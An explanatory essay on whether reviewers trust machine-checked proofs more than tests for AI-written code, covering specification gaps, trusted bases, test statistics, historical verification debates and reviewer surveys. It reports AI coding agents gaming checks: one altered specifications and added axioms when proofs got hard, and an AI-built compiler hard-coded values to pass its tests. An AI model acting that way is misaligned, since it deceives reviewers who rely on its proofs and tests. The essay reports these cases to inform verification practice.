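# Whether people trust machine-written proofs more than machine-written tests

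## Tests, property-based tests and proofs as evidence that code is correct

A program is correct when it does what people want from it. Programmers have mostly judged correctness by testing, which means running the program on some inputs and comparing the results with what they expect. In formal verification, which is rarer, people write down in a mathematical language what the program must do, prove that it does so, and have a second program check each step of the proof. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, but it remained niche because it took far more labour than programming (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding*).

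Large language models have loosened that constraint. They now write programs, test suites and proofs, so a reviewer who has to approve an AI-written change may also receive ordinary tests, property-based tests, or a proof that a tool such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Dafny has accepted. Whether reviewers trust the proof more than the tests is a separate question from whether they should. Both answers depend on what each kind of evidence covers, as a very small program can show.

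### One function, three kinds of evidence

Suppose an AI system has written a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order, and the reviewer would rather not work through the code line by line.

A unit test runs the function on an input that the tester chose. In the programming language Python:

```python
def test_small_list():
    assert my_sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
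```

The first line names the test. The word `assert` makes the test fail if the condition after it is false. `[3, 1, 2]` is the input, and `[1, 2, 3]` is the answer somebody worked out beforehand. Testers call the part of a test that determines the correct output the test oracle, which here is the second list. A pass shows that the function handles this one input. It is a question of probability how much many passing tests should raise confidence about untried inputs.

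A property-based test replaces the worked-out answer with a general rule, and a library generates the inputs. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an AI agent write such tests for a hundred Python packages, using a library called Hypothesis. For the sort, leaving out the import lines, a test of this kind could be:

```python
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_output_in_order(xs):
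    out = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))
```

The line with `@given` makes Hypothesis generate many lists of integers and run the test once with each as `xs`. The expression `out[1:]` is the output without its first element, so `zip` pairs each element with the next one. The last line checks that no element is larger than the one after it. The oracle is now a rule, and the tester no longer has to foresee the awkward inputs. But the tester has to think of a rule worth checking, which Maaz and colleagues give as the main reason the technique is less popular than tests with fixed examples.

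Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning a tool in which people write theorems and have the computer check the proofs. Suppose the function also exists in Lean, as `mySort`. A theorem about it could start like this:

```lean
theorem mySort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  ...
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces `xs`, which stands for any list of natural numbers. The second line is the statement. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` holds of a list when each element is less than or equal to every element after it. The dots after `:= by` stand in for the proof.

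The statement is a formal specification, a machine-readable description of what the program must do. More exactly, it is a postcondition, a condition that a function's result must satisfy. In Dafny, a language built for verification, programmers write postconditions next to the code in `ensures` clauses. Once Lean, Rocq or Dafny accepts the argument for the statement, that argument is a machine-checked proof.

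A proof by mathematical induction can cover infinitely many lists in a finite text, which no test run can do. The Lean course page *Specifications in Practice* works through such a proof for insertion sort, an algorithm that sorts everything after the first element and then inserts the first element where it belongs. The proof shows that the empty list is in order, and that inserting a number into an ordered list in this way leaves the list in order. Every list can be built from the empty list by adding elements one at a time, so the output is in order whatever the length of the input.

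### The specification gap

Now suppose that the AI system delivers this instead:

```lean
def mySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []
```

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the theorem above is true of this function and has a one-line proof, which Lean correctly accepts. The Python version passes the property-based test on every list that Hypothesis generates, and would still pass after a million more runs, but it fails the unit test immediately.

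Both kinds of evidence rely on the same rule, and that rule is flawed because "the output is in order" is only part of what people mean by sorting. The difference between a formal specification and what people wanted is called the specification gap, and a formal statement that does not match the meaning of its informal source is called a misformalization. A proof removes the doubt about untried inputs, but it doesn't reduce the doubt about whether the specification matches what people wanted.

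Published specifications are sometimes so weak that a trivial program satisfies them. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends property-based testing as a defence against AI-written bugs, illustrates the method with a sorting test that checks only that neighbouring elements are in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Bursuc and colleagues found the same weakness in specifications meant for proofs. They study vericoding, their term for having a language model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. In a random sample of specifications that a language model had translated, they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost content in translation, and in others the people who wrote the originals had left out part of their own plain-language description.

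A weak specification can do more harm in vericoding than it would with a human programmer. Someone who writes a working sorting function and then proves a weak theorem about it still has a working sorting function. In vericoding, the model may rewrite the program between attempts to make the proof easier, and the program that is easiest to prove correct under a weak specification can be useless.

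The repair is to require as well that the output be a rearrangement of the input:

```lean
theorem mySort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (mySort xs).Perm xs
```

The symbol `∧` means "and". `Perm` holds when two lists contain the same elements, each the same number of times. The property-based test needs the same addition, such as `assert Counter(out) == Counter(xs)`, where `Counter` counts how often each value occurs.

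A property for sorting needs to count how often each value appears. Maaz and colleagues gave their agent a sample property that compares the *set* of values before and after sorting. A set ignores repeats, so a function that turns `[2, 2, 1]` into `[1, 2]` satisfies it. This is a small loss for a bug-hunting agent, which will only miss some bugs. It is a bigger problem for a reviewer who approves code because it satisfies the property. The table compares four candidate programs on the checks so far.

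| Program | Unit test on `[3, 1, 2]` | Output in order | Same set of values | Rearrangement of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real sort | passes | holds | holds | holds |
| Always returns the empty list | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Returns its input unchanged | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Sorts, but drops duplicates | passes | holds | holds | fails |

Only the real sort satisfies both order and rearrangement. If a property is marked "fails" in the table, some input violates it. A property-based test reveals the fault only if it generates such an input, while an attempt to prove the property in Lean cannot succeed. If a property is marked "holds", the test and the proof equally mislead a reader who thinks that property is all that sorting requires.

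Even teachers of the subject make mistakes in specifications. *Specifications in Practice* claims that returning an empty list would satisfy the condition that the output be a rearrangement of the input, but this is true only when the input is empty. Returning the input unchanged would be a correct example. The same page describes `Pairwise` as comparing adjacent elements, when it compares all pairs. The two comparisons are equivalent for numbers in ascending order, but that equivalence needs to be proved. The Coq textbook chapter *Insertion Sort* gives two definitions of "sorted" and has students prove that each implies the other. Agreement between two differently worded definitions is decent evidence that neither contains a blunder, but it doesn't prove that they capture what people want, and the chapter states that no such proof is possible.

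If a theorem says that a sorting function's output is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of its input, it completely determines the output for plain numbers, because a list of numbers has only one ascending arrangement. The theorem doesn't limit running time, so an impractically slow function could still satisfy it. For customer records sorted by surname, a similar theorem would also not determine which of two customers named Smith comes first.

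### What the checker does, and what it takes for granted

Lean stores each finished proof as an expression in a small formal language. Every expression in that language has a type, and a statement such as "the output is in order" is itself a type. A component called the kernel works out the proof's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement to be proved.

The kernel checks an expression the same way wherever it came from. People usually build proofs with tactics, which are programs that search for the next steps and can be complicated and buggy. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, stresses that tactics don't need to be trusted, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The same reasoning applies to a language model. If an AI system hallucinates a step in a proof, the kernel rejects the proof, but no comparable check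 catches a hallucinated oracle in a unit test.

A proof still depends on its trusted base, which is everything it relies on without proving. In Lean, this includes the consistency of the logic, the kernel's code, the hardware and operating system, and any axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare a new axiom, including one that amounts to "this program is correct". Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises readers to look for any beyond the three standard ones. The list also shows whether the theorem depends on `sorry`, a placeholder that lets users postpone a proof.

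Running the program adds to the trusted base. The theorem is about `mySort` as a mathematical function inside Lean. To produce an executable, Lean's compiler translates that function into C, and a C compiler translates the C into machine code. A bug in either compiler can break the program even if the proof is correct. More generally, a proof about software relies on a model of the machine, and the real machine may differ from it. Tests have an advantage here because they run the compiled program on real hardware, though only on the inputs tried.

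Kernels have bugs as well. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a July release note in The Lean Language Reference, reports that Ramana Kumar discovered that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this flaw but had a different one, and Kumar demonstrated that an attacker could exploit both at once. The developers have fixed both. An honest mistake would be very unlikely to trigger such a flaw, but the manual's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead.

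### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, split the problem of believing such a proof into two questions. The first is whether the text is a derivation in the formal system, which a machine can check. The second is whether the theorem means what people claim it means, which no machine can check because it requires comparing the theorem with an informal idea in somebody's head.

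His division of labour depends on the checker being simple enough for people to understand and believe. He repeats J Moore's remark about NQTHM, an early prover, that for years anyone who wanted to believe all its results would have done better to read the proofs, because the prover's code was longer than all of them combined. With a small checker, the reader can skip the proof and its intermediate lemmas, but must still study the final statement, the assumptions, and every definition on which the statement directly or indirectly depends.

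A reader can check a program's specification without reading the proof, which is often much longer. In *Specifications in Practice*, insertion sort takes six lines of code, four of specification and about sixty of proof. The saving was much larger in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, where Spiwack (2026) had a coding agent build and verify a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. He admits he does not understand the proof file, which has more than 7,000 lines, but he does not need to understand it to trust that the theorem is valid. When he got an important intermediate condition wrong, the agent failed to complete the proof, and he corrected the condition. Errors in the middle of a proof tend to be caught this way, but an error in the final statement may not be.

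A reviewer can misread what has been proved by relying on the names in the statement without checking their definitions. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a Dafny example in which a function should return the largest number in a list. The function's postcondition uses a condition named `MaxCorrect`, which only requires the result to be zero or more. Dafny therefore accepts the function even though it returns 0 for the list `[5, 3, 7]`.

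Vempaty and colleagues use the example to distinguish three meanings of "verified". The first is that the checker accepted the file, which is all that a green tick next to the code establishes. The second is that the proof refers to the intended specification. Acceptance does not guarantee this, because a Dafny method with no postcondition can pass the checker while proving little beyond the absence of certain crashes and endless loops. The third is that the specification expresses what the user wanted.

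AI agents can also change the statement being proved without anyone noticing. Spiwack found that his agent altered specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms when proofs became difficult. Such edits are hard to spot among thousands of changed lines, so he recommends keeping the important statements visually separate from everything else. Lean's developers have a stricter version of the same idea. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file and is responsible for getting it right. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof in isolation, checks it, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

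### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Whether people trust proofs more can mean several things, which psychologists who study automation would distinguish. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) supplies the standard vocabulary. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, so a reviewer who approves AI-written code because of its tests relies on those tests, whatever the reviewer feels about them.

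Trust influences what people do but does not fully determine it. A reviewer with forty changes waiting may approve code they distrust, and a developer who fully trusts a proof may still run the tests because company policy requires it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, objects that some studies treat a high acceptance rate for AI suggestions as trust, even though many developers use these assistants while doubting their accuracy.

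*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) measured reported trust and behavior separately in an online experiment with 34 participants. Participants accepted or rejected code changes with help from an AI reviewer that gave more or less explanation. More explanation raised reported trust, but reported trust did not correlate with whether participants followed the AI's recommendation. An experiment this small could easily have missed a weak correlation, so the result is better read as a warning about how trust is measured than as proof that reported trust and behavior are unrelated.

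How much people *should* trust something depends on what it can do, and trust that matches capability is called calibrated. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, and operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. A reviewer who approves the empty-list sort because Lean accepted its proof is overtrusting. One who has read and understood the full sorting theorem, but still insists on trying hundreds of lists by hand in case the proof missed one, is closer to distrust.

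Lee and See also ask whether trust is specific to particular parts of a system or applies to the whole. For proofs, this distinction seems to matter most. Someone can reasonably have strong trust in Lean's kernel and still be deeply suspicious of a specification that an AI system just wrote. A survey question about trust in "formally verified code" doesn't separate trust in the kernel from trust in the specification.

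As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives reviewers the same AI-written code with either tests or a machine-checked proof. The closest controlled studies vary other factors. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews one that asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, varying the revision's complexity and whether it was labeled as written by a human or an AI. It also reviews one with 28 participants that tested how developers inspect and repair generated code once they know a language model wrote it.

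## What passing tests and checked proofs can each establish

If testers draw inputs at random, they can use simple probability to work out how much reassurance a run of passes should provide. A proof involves no sampling, so its reassurance has to be estimated by listing the ways a proved program can still misbehave and adding up their chances.

### How many tests rule out a failure rate

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs its users give it. A tester who draws one of those inputs at random sees a pass with probability 1 − p. If the tester draws n inputs independently, the chance that every test passes is

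(1 − p)^n

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 0.905 probability of passing 1,000 tests. A service running that program on a million requests a day would fail about 100 times daily.

To exclude a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester must run enough tests that a program with that failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time. For n tests, this means (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Excluding a rate of one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests, all of which must pass, and excluding one in a billion takes about three billion. The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the chance that this particular program is good, which also depends on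 how often programs from the same source are bad.

The calculation holds only if the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only a share d of them, each test exposes the fault with probability pd, and the tester needs about 3/(pd) tests. With d = 0.1, the tester needs 300,000 tests instead of 30,000. With d = 0, no number of tests is enough, as happened when a test checked only the order of the output and the sorting function always returned an empty list.

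The test inputs also have to resemble the ones in real use. Amrollahi and colleagues recall the binary search in Java's standard library, which found the middle of a range by computing `(lo + hi) / 2`. For very large arrays, the sum exceeded the largest number the variable could hold. The bug survived for nearly a decade because nobody tested it with big enough arrays, so p was zero among the inputs that testers tried. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, contrasts testing a program with test-driving a car. A short drive tells an experienced motorist a lot about how the car will climb a hill, but a program is more like a car that drives perfectly until exactly 26 leaves pass under it and then blows up.

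Testers aim hand-picked tests and property-based generators at awkward inputs, such as empty lists and enormous numbers, which often exposes a bug much sooner than random sampling would. But because these inputs don't imitate real use, 30,000 passes can't be converted into a failure rate for users.

AI coding agents make the calculation even less reliable, because they usually run the tests, see a failure, edit the program and try again. If 20 faulty programs each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The problem is worse if the agent can see the tests, because it can then write code that handles only those inputs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, describes a C compiler, built by AI agents, with hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. New tests that the agent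 has never seen would restore the bound.

Amrollahi and colleagues add two arguments that don't depend on probability. The first is that a test suite is finite. A function of a single 64-bit number has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. This seems to rule out reaching certainty by testing. The second is that some properties, such as whether a program ever stops, are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. That is a theorem, but I don't think it adds much here.

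A tester can't tell from an unfinished run whether a particular program will ever finish, because a run that hasn't finished after an hour may still finish in the next minute. A proof can show that the program will finish by identifying a quantity that shrinks at every step and cannot shrink forever.

### What can still go wrong after a proof

Suppose a checker has accepted a proof that a program meets its specification. The program will do what people want if the specification captures everything they want, the proof's model of the machine and its surroundings matches reality, and the checker accepts only valid proofs. So if the program misbehaves, at least one of those conditions is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which gives

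P(wrong behaviour) ≤ P(wrong specification) + P(wrong model) + P(wrong checker)

The inequality holds even if the errors tend to occur together. A similar sum works for tests, but a wrong oracle replaces the wrong specification, and the sum needs a term for faults on untried inputs. If the tests run on the same kind of machine that users have, the model and checker terms disappear. All the numbers in this table are invented.

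| Source of error | Tests of a general rule | Proof of the same rule | Tests against an older, trusted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle or specification | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Untried inputs | 5% | none | 1% |
| Model of the environment | none | 0.5% | none |
| Checker | none | 0.01% | none |
| Upper limit on wrong behaviour | 7% | 2.51% | 1.5% |

If the proof and the tests check the same rule, the proof has the lower total as long as its model and checker are more dependable than the sampling they replace. Tests with a better oracle can have the lower total. The totals are upper limits on risk, so a lower total doesn't guarantee a lower risk. They do show that reducing the specification risk is a better use of effort than perfecting the checker, since halving that risk would lower the proof's total by one percentage point and a perfect checker would lower it by only 0.01.

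Combining the two kinds of evidence helps more. If tests against the older program would miss 30% of specification errors, the chance that such an error exists and escapes notice falls from 2% to 0.6%. Developers of verified software still test it. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof, test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, and whether the interface is what they intended. They also test speed and how the kernel works with various libraries.

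### One misunderstanding in both places

The 30% figure holds only if the tests and the specification don't contain the same mistake, which is doubtful when one language model writes everything.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. The request could mean keeping one copy of each number, which turns `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` into `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves `[1, 3, 4]`. A model might assume the first meaning when the user wants the second. It might then write code for the first meaning, a unit test that expects `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and a theorem that the output has no repeats and contains the same values as the input. The test would pass and Lean would accept the proof, but the program would not do what the user wanted.

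Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misreads 5% of requests. If a separate author writes the oracle and independently makes the same misreading 5% of the time, both are wrong in the same way in 0.25% of cases. If the model writes both the code and the oracle from a single reading, that happens in 5% of cases. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that tests are no longer independent evidence when AI writes them along with the code.

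Tests that a model writes for its own code can still catch slips. A model that understands the request but types `<` where it needs `<=` may well fail its own test, and it won't be able to prove a theorem that the slip makes false. Agreement between code and specification is therefore decent evidence that the model made no such slip, but very weak evidence that it understood the request.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proving a program consistent with its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. They added that real projects break this rule, because programmers revise the program with the specification in mind and revise the specification after watching the program fail. The rule seems too strict. If a user reads the theorem and agrees that it expresses what they want, it doesn't matter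 that the same model wrote both the theorem and the program, because the user has judged the theorem independently.

Taking the specification from the code makes the problem worse. *Agentic AI Software Engineer* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) ranks formal proofs above tests as a source of trust, but it also suggests inferring what each function should do from the existing program, which may have bugs. The inferred specification may simply describe a bug, just as machine-written tests sometimes confirm buggy code.

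De Moura thinks proof has an advantage here because it requires every assumption to be stated. He describes a project in which Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, provided the data is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes. The size limit is part of the theorem, so a reader can see it. But a proof reveals only the assumptions the program needs to satisfy the theorem. In the duplicates example, the program needs none, so the proof doesn't reveal the misunderstanding.

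### The disputes of 1979 and 1988

De Millo and colleagues treated independence as a side issue. Their main claim was that mathematicians come to believe theorems through discussion and use rather than formal logic. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. This process builds confidence and exposes errors. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

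They argued that nobody gives a program's proof this attention because it is long, shallow and dull, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know the limits within which the program works, and may have removed safeguards that now seem unnecessary. They called this danger the Titanic effect. As an early sign of it, they quoted the designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, who had made no special provision for handling run-time errors. They also predicted that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for any real program.

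That prediction failed. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, lists a verified operating system kernel, C compiler and cryptographic protocol stack. The kernel, seL4, had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof in 2009. Pollack also answers much of the objection about reading, by arguing that people can trust a small checker without reading the proof. But the Titanic effect is a claim about how people behave, so no proof can refute it. A team that drops its tests because it has a proof loses a good way to notice a wrong specification.

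The journal printed replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who defended verification, pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. But he conceded that a proof does not show that the specification is right. He expected bugs in verified programs to be like a cheque for $0.00 that goes out because nobody specified that it shouldn't. He thought specification errors usually outnumbered programming errors. Richard Hill, who sided with De Millo and colleagues, considered them much more serious and often very expensive to fix. If both were right, specification errors do more harm in total than programming errors, but both men were relying on experience rather than counts of errors.

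Leslie Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* compared testing to geometry before Euclid, when people could only try a theorem on some diagrams, and called an unverified program a conjecture. De Millo and colleagues answered that there was no objective evidence that proving worked as well as even ad hoc testing, only testimonials from the people who did the proving. In a later comment on the letter, Lamport said their paper made excellent observations. But he complained that it compared sensible engineers who ignore verification with the most naive supporters of verification, and he admitted there were quite a few of those.

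Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that no deduction can guarantee the physical effects of running a program on a computer, even in theory. He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, because those are logical structures. Ten researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) that he was attacking a parody, since the field did not promise absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that the computer scientists Hoare and Dijkstra had promised exactly that, and that a physical system can be verified in a relative sense but never conclusively.

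Fetzer argues that the model term in the sum can never be zero, and his critics didn't claim otherwise. Paulson considers the argument valid only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. Ladkin's mailing-list post *Fetzer* (2019) offers a quicker refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is always true, a single step of logic proves that the program satisfies it. This refutes the literal claim, but a reviewer would learn nothing about the program from the proof.

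### The case for proofs now that AI writes code

Long proofs are less of an obstacle if a language model writes them and a small checker verifies them. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. If the checker rejects a hallucinated proof, the agent tries again. Programmers would eventually ignore the code, as they now ignore compiled machine code. He accepts that the difficulty then moves to the specification, but says that writing one is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. If machines write the proofs, however, the relevant comparison is between reading a specification and reading the code or its tests, and he doesn't show that the specification is easier to get right than those.

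De Moura, who has an obvious interest in Lean's success, argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy but cannot game a proof. Such a system can still exploit a weak specification, as in the empty-list sort. His argument about combining components is harder to rebut. Two components can each pass their own tests but fail when combined because they make different assumptions about each other. If each has a proof against a shared specification, people can combine them and keep the guarantee, but only for what the specification covers.

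Amrollahi and colleagues want coding benchmarks to require proofs. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write Lean functions and ran each task's tests. The same model then had up to 50 attempts to prove its function correct and, if those failed, 50 to prove it wrong. On the 189 tasks in the Verina benchmark, Claude proved 29 of its functions correct and none wrong. Another 113 passed the tests but were proved neither correct nor wrong. So the experiment showed no case of a bad function passing the tests, and the researchers concede that most of the undecided functions are probably correct. They measured how often a model could supply a proof, and acknowledge that a stronger prover would change the result.

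They also studied six real bugs in Python libraries that the projects' own tests had missed. One was in SymPy's generator of derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the input instead of the input itself, so it failed only on unsorted inputs. A short Lean specification exposes the bug on the list `[1, 0]`. But the researchers wrote the specifications from the bug reports and selected the six cases from about twenty attempts. A programmer with the same report could have written a unit test for `[1, 0]`. The specification covers more inputs than that test, although, as they point out, a filter that rejects every candidate would satisfy it.

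Lahiri treats tests, run-time assertions and provable contracts as specifications of increasing strength. He sees validating them as the bottleneck, because only users know what they meant. The tool TiCoder therefore generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those outputs. If the candidates for the duplicates request included both readings, the user's answer would show which one was meant.

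Tests can also check a specification before any code exists. A tool confirms that the specification accepts a known correct output, then alters the output and checks whether the specification rejects it. Lahiri reports the result of this check on a Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification strong, but it didn't require every shared element to be in the result. It required only that everything in the result occur in both arrays, so an empty list satisfied it.

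### Whether the reviewer's work shrinks or only moves

Wang and colleagues doubt that machine-written tests save effort by default. They describe "a lateral shift, not reduction" in cognitive load, because users must check whether the tests capture their intent as well as check the code. Joshua Turner made a similar complaint about specifications in the 1979 letters. He expected a formal specification to be about as long as the program and just as prone to error, so a verifier could show only that the two agree.

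How far Turner was right depends on the software. The zlib theorem takes only three lines for a whole compression format, but it is incomplete, because an equation of the same form would hold if compression and decompression both returned their input unchanged. A reviewer needs other evidence that the data gets smaller and that other programs can read it. The project supplied some by running zlib's existing tests. Payroll software supports Turner much less. De Millo and colleagues mention the French national railway, whose payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A full specification has to include those rates, and somebody has to check them whether the program comes with tests or a proof.

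## Surveys of what code reviewers accept as evidence

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, published in October 2026, Md Shamimur Rahman and three colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. They asked how respondents decide whether to approve a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Each respondent answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI, and about half had reviewed more than 40.

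### Looking at tests more and relying on them less

Nearly two-thirds of respondents (64.9%) started with less trust in AI-written code than in human-written code, and 10.9% started with more. The table shows the percentage who chose each answer to the later questions.

| Question and answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **What most often makes you approve?** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0 | 23.8 |
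| I can reason through all critical cases | 28.5 | 55.2 |
| The author's or prompter's explanation | 15.9 | 8.8 |
| **What if you can't verify one part in time?** | | |
| Block the change until somebody resolves the doubt | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7 | 28.7 |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8 | 5.5 |
| **How do you check difficult logic?** | | |
| Run or inspect tests | 52.1 | 65.0 |
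| Simulate the code mentally | 56.4 | 46.2 |
| Rewrite some of it | 11.1 | 20.5 |
| **What makes you stop and ask for more?** | | |
| Missing or weak tests | 47.7 | 46.9 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the ones for explanations and for missing or weak tests.

More reviewers run or inspect the tests for AI-written code than for human-written code, but fewer approve the change because of them. These answers are compatible, because a failing test is a good reason to reject a change whoever wrote the test, while a pass is weak evidence if the test checks the wrong thing. Missing tests stop a review about equally often for both kinds of code, so reviewers still expect AI-written code to come with tests. Only 15.0% said that, when checking difficult AI-written logic, they trust it if the tests pass.

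The question about approval allowed only one answer, so reviewers who didn't choose tests for AI-written code may still value them. The fall in the share choosing tests, from 41.0% to 23.8%, means only that something else more often decided whether they approved the code. Half of the respondents gave the same answer for both kinds of code. Among those who changed, 44 moved from tests to their own reasoning and six moved the other way.

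Oddly, more reviewers rely on their own reasoning while fewer simulate the code mentally. Perhaps they do more of that reasoning with the program running. When respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they take, running the code came seventh for human-written changes and fifth for AI-written ones.

The questionnaire's design probably widened some of these gaps. The human and AI versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human version first, and the introduction told respondents that the study compared the two. Respondents who had just described how they treat a colleague's code may have felt they should sound stricter about a machine's. They may also have pictured different kinds of changes for the two versions, since AI-written pull requests in their projects could be larger or come from strangers. The researchers therefore don't attribute the differences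 to authorship alone.

### What reviewers dislike about machine-written tests

The researchers also asked respondents to explain in their own words what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 225 who answered, 158 described them as harder, and 25 of those complained about weak or misleading evidence, including tests, comments and descriptions of the change. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

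A more specific complaint appears in a companion paper by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, where a respondent says that AI often "hallucinates mock data, tests tautologies, or misses critical edge cases" while making test coverage look perfect. Mock data stands in for the real data a program would receive, so a test can pass on invented records that look nothing like the real ones. A tautological test checks something that is true whatever the program does, for example:

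```python
assert my_sort(xs) == my_sort(xs)
```

Any function that returns the same output each time passes this test, including one that always returns an empty list. Coverage tools would still count the lines the test ran, because they record which code ran and not whether anybody checked the result.

A proof can't miss an edge case that its theorem covers, but the theorem could be trivial, like a test that always passes, or it could assume unrealistic inputs. A respondent who trusts only the code might reject a proof as just more machine-generated evidence, or accept it because a separate program has checked it.

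Weak tests were far from the most common complaint in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of the 158 respondents, 64 wrote that AI-written changes lack project context, such as undocumented constraints and business rules. A proof doesn't help much with this, because a model without that context will leave the same rules out of its theorem. Another 47 complained that the code had no accountable author to explain and maintain it, which a proof doesn't provide either. Proofs look more useful for addressing the concern of the 46 who wrote that AI-written code seems right but hides subtle errors, provided that the specification rules those errors out.

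### When passing tests are enough

How far reviewers rely on tests depends heavily on the kind of change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* adds detail but no independent confirmation, because it seems to use the same questionnaire as *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Both report 261 responses, 239 of them usable, and the same ethics approval number. Respondents imagined a change that had passed continuous integration (the automated checks a project runs on each proposed change) and rated how likely they were to accept it without asking for more explanation. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely".

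| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Documentation | 85.4 | 66.9 |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5 | 61.5 |
| Refactoring | 52.3 | 19.7 |
| Performance | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| Concurrency | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| Complex new features | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4 | 5.4 |

These gaps may be inflated too, because the AI version came second and emphasized human explanation more. Rahman and colleagues treat them as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

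The lower rows show that reviewers doubt tests even when a person wrote the code. If a colleague's change to concurrent code, which runs several tasks at once, passes its tests, only about one in eight reviewers would accept it without further explanation. Some bugs in such code appear only when the tasks interleave in a particular order, which a test run may never produce. Because so few reviewers accept these changes from a colleague, AI authorship can't lower acceptance much further.

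The largest drop is for refactoring, which means rewriting code without changing what it does. This is also where a proof might help most, because its specification is unusually easy to write. If somebody replaces `oldSort` with `newSort`, the theorem can be:

```lean
theorem same_result (xs : List Nat) :
    newSort xs = oldSort xs
```

When a theorem states that a refactored sorting function returns the same results as `oldSort`, the old function serves as the specification, so nobody has to define sorting. The new function must reproduce any bugs in `oldSort`, as a faithful refactoring should. The theorem doesn't cover speed, and real refactorings often involve files, databases and other programs that are much harder to describe in a theorem. Still, researchers could start with refactoring to study whether proofs regain the trust that tests lose.

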